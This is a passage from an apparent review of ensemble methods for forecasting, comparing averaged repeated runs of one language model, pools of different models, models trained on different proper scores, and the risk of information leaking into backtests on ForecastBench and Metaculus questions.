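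A single electricity series is also weak evidence. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 ensemble methods on 50 data sets and found consistent gains from stacking, which trains a model to combine other models' forecasts. The choice of models to combine matters too. In *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* (Kayaalp, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), collections of specialist models beat collections of independently trained generalists.

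### Asking a language model several times

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different probabilities when it answers the same question twice. Murphy built a forecaster on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that searches the web for up to ten steps, updating a probability and a written summary of the evidence at each step. It ran five times on each of 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines questions from prediction markets with questions about whether a published statistic will rise.

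Murphy reports the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Converted back to Brier scores, the results on the market questions were about 0.061 for one run, 0.054 for the average of three and 0.052 for the average of five. On the statistics questions, the score fell only from 0.176 to 0.171. Averaging three runs gave 84% of the improvement from averaging five on the market questions, close to the 83% that follows from Räisä and Honkela's rule for ensemble size. If that rule holds here, averaging infinitely many runs instead of five would lower the score by only another 0.002.

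These figures are for averaged logits, whose advantage over averaged probabilities was only 0.2 index points overall and could be due to chance.

Murphy also tried multiplying the mean logit by a factor between 0 and 1, which pulls the pooled forecast towards 0.5. On ForecastBench the best factor was 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. On 113 questions from a tournament for AI forecasters run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a factor below 1 helped. Human crowds in the Good Judgment Project needed factors of around 2 or 3, which push the pooled forecast away from 0.5. One would expect this difference if people disagree partly because they know different things, while runs of one model disagree mostly by chance.

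The best factor was 1, but the range stopped there, so a larger factor, which would extremise the forecast, might have been better still. Platt scaling after pooling allows larger factors. On ForecastBench it improved the overall index by at most 0.4 points, again within the range of chance. On the Metaculus questions it lowered the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.136, but the 95% interval for 0.136 runs from 0.10 to 0.18.

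Averaging a language model's repeated answers resembles bagging but removes less variance. Repeated sampling doesn't change the trained model, so the average converges to that model's mean forecast, including the errors it learned from its training data. The variance between training samples remains, as it does in experiments that change only a network's random seed.

Unlike bagged trees, the runs can also differ in what they find. One of the Metaculus questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Murphy's five runs had an average of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. One run found that the site uses static map images, which its owners seldom redraw, and ended with a forecast of 0.28. The name did not appear, so averaging diluted useful evidence from that run.

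The gain from averaging repeated runs also depends on the questions. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* describes a test on 200 questions chosen because Gemini 3 Pro's live runs on them had scored badly and disagreed with one another. Averaging should help more on these questions than on ordinary ones because there is more variance to remove.

### Pools of different models

If runs of one model share its errors, other models may make different ones. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked how best to divide five samples per question among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had fine-tuned on forecasting questions. They averaged the probabilities, clipped the average to between 5% and 95%, and scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing the samples on the same 113 Metaculus questions.

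The best ensemble took two samples from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok ranked third on its own but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other commercial models. Removing it raised the log score of the best remaining ensemble by about 0.012 (lower is better). Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini raised it by less than 0.001, because each could replace the other.

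Aitchison and colleagues conclude that drawing many samples from the best single model is a mistake. With five samples, they could not have found otherwise, because they allowed at most three per model. They also chose the best division of samples among models using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the size of the differences.

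Murphy's results on mixing models are less favourable. On the same 113 questions, adding Kimi to Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the log score by about 0.017, but then adding the smaller Gemini 3 Flash cancelled most of the gain. On ForecastBench, every added model made the pool worse. The models there shared prompts, tools and search results and made nearly identical forecasts, so the weaker models reduced the pool's accuracy and added hardly any diversity.

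*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models and concludes that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. By the variance formula for averages, three are worth 1.2, and 1.3 is the limit for infinitely many. The conclusion may still be too pessimistic, because some of the correlation comes from noise in the outcomes, which no forecaster could remove. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even models that reason quite differently have correlated errors.

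A learned combination can do more than an equal average. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, looked for pairs of weaker models that could match a stronger one without using its forecasts. From 70 language-model forecasters in ForecastBench, they formed 16 groups that had answered the same questions, and fitted weights for each pair on separate training data. The weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could recalibrate the forecasts as well as pool them. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest model. In the other five, at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score.

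Peng and colleagues identified the strongest model in each group by its test score, which makes it a demanding benchmark. But with about 70 pairs of weaker models per group, one pair may beat it by chance. They found no consistent benefit from combining more than two models. They cite boosting as a precedent for building a strong forecaster from weak ones, but their method weights finished forecasts and does not fit new models to the remaining errors.

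Language models can also exchange arguments before they forecast. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), such deliberation improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model.

### Training a model on different scores

Training copies of one model on different scores could also produce ensemble members that differ. Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events with known outcomes. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. Training then made the answers that scored better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely. They ran this procedure separately with each of five proper scores and tested each resulting model on 965 other questions, with five samples per question.

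Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, so the choice of score can change which forecasts training favours. If the sampled forecasts for a question are 0.5 and 0.9 and the true probability is 0.72, training on the Brier score favours 0.9 and training on the log score favours 0.5.

The two beta scores in the table are defined by their weight w(q), the curvature of the entropy. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.1, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 0.5. The last three columns give the contributions of bias, information and noise to the improvement under the bias-information-noise model, as shares of the untrained model's Brier score.

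| Trained on | Brier score | Log score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.559 | | | |

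Bias reduction is the largest component of the improvement for every score, though only barely for Beta(8,8). Among human forecasters, noise reduction was the largest. The models trained on the log and Brier scores are almost equally accurate, but the log-score model's forecasts contain less noise and less information.

A check with three training seeds supports only part of this. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for models trained on the log score and 0.1662 for models trained on the Brier score, which reverses the order in the table. The scores of the Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682 depending only on the seed. The difference in information and noise persisted across the seeds.

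Turtel and colleagues also report the Brier score of the median of the five samples. For the untrained model it was 0.1788, compared with an average of 0.1861 for single samples, an improvement of 0.0073. The trained models already forecast better, and taking the median improved their scores by less, between 0.0026 and 0.0038. Turtel and colleagues suggest pooling models trained on different scores, since their errors may complement one another, but they did not test this.

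### Live tournaments and backtests

In a live tournament, forecasters commit to a probability before anyone knows the outcome, whereas in a backtest, researchers run a system on questions that have already been settled and try to hide later information from it. The studies of repeated sampling and mixed models by Murphy and by Aitchison and colleagues are backtests. Turtel and colleagues also used past events and cut off the news articles at the forecast date.

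Answers can leak into a backtest in two ways. The model may have learned the outcome in training, which researchers try to prevent by choosing questions from after the model's training data ends. Its web searches may also return pages written after the forecast date. Aitchison and colleagues describe their evidence as what was available at prediction time, but they state that their searches were limited by the date each question was settled, which is later.

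Murphy filtered search results by date and then had a second language model audit those that got through. The auditor flagged 21 of nearly 1,400 results (1.5%) for containing later information, which affected 14 of the 76 audited questions for which the system had searched the web (18%). These leaks matter because later information can greatly improve the score. When Murphy deliberately removed the date limit, the Brier score on market questions fell from about 0.025 to 0.008.

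A leak would help single runs and averages of five alike, so the comparison between them is fairly reliable. Comparisons with outside systems are less so. Murphy's forecaster beat several leading entries on ForecastBench, but those teams had submitted their forecasts live. Murphy's Platt scaling also used the outcomes of other questions from the same dates, which a live forecaster would not have had.

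The live ForecastBench ranking of April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, shows no clear advantage for pooling. The leading AI entry, an ensemble from a team called Cassi, had a Brier score of 0.103. A single prompt to Gemini 3 Pro that included the market price, with no search, had 0.104, and the median forecast of human superforecasters had 0.085. These scores are converted from an index that adjusts for question difficulty. The entries answered different sets of questions, and the ranking does not separate the effect of Cassi's pooling from that of the rest of its system.

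Murphy notes that ForecastBench accepts two variants of a system per fortnight and reports results only after 50 days, so a live test of pooling alone that compared one, three and five runs, each with two ways of averaging, would take months.
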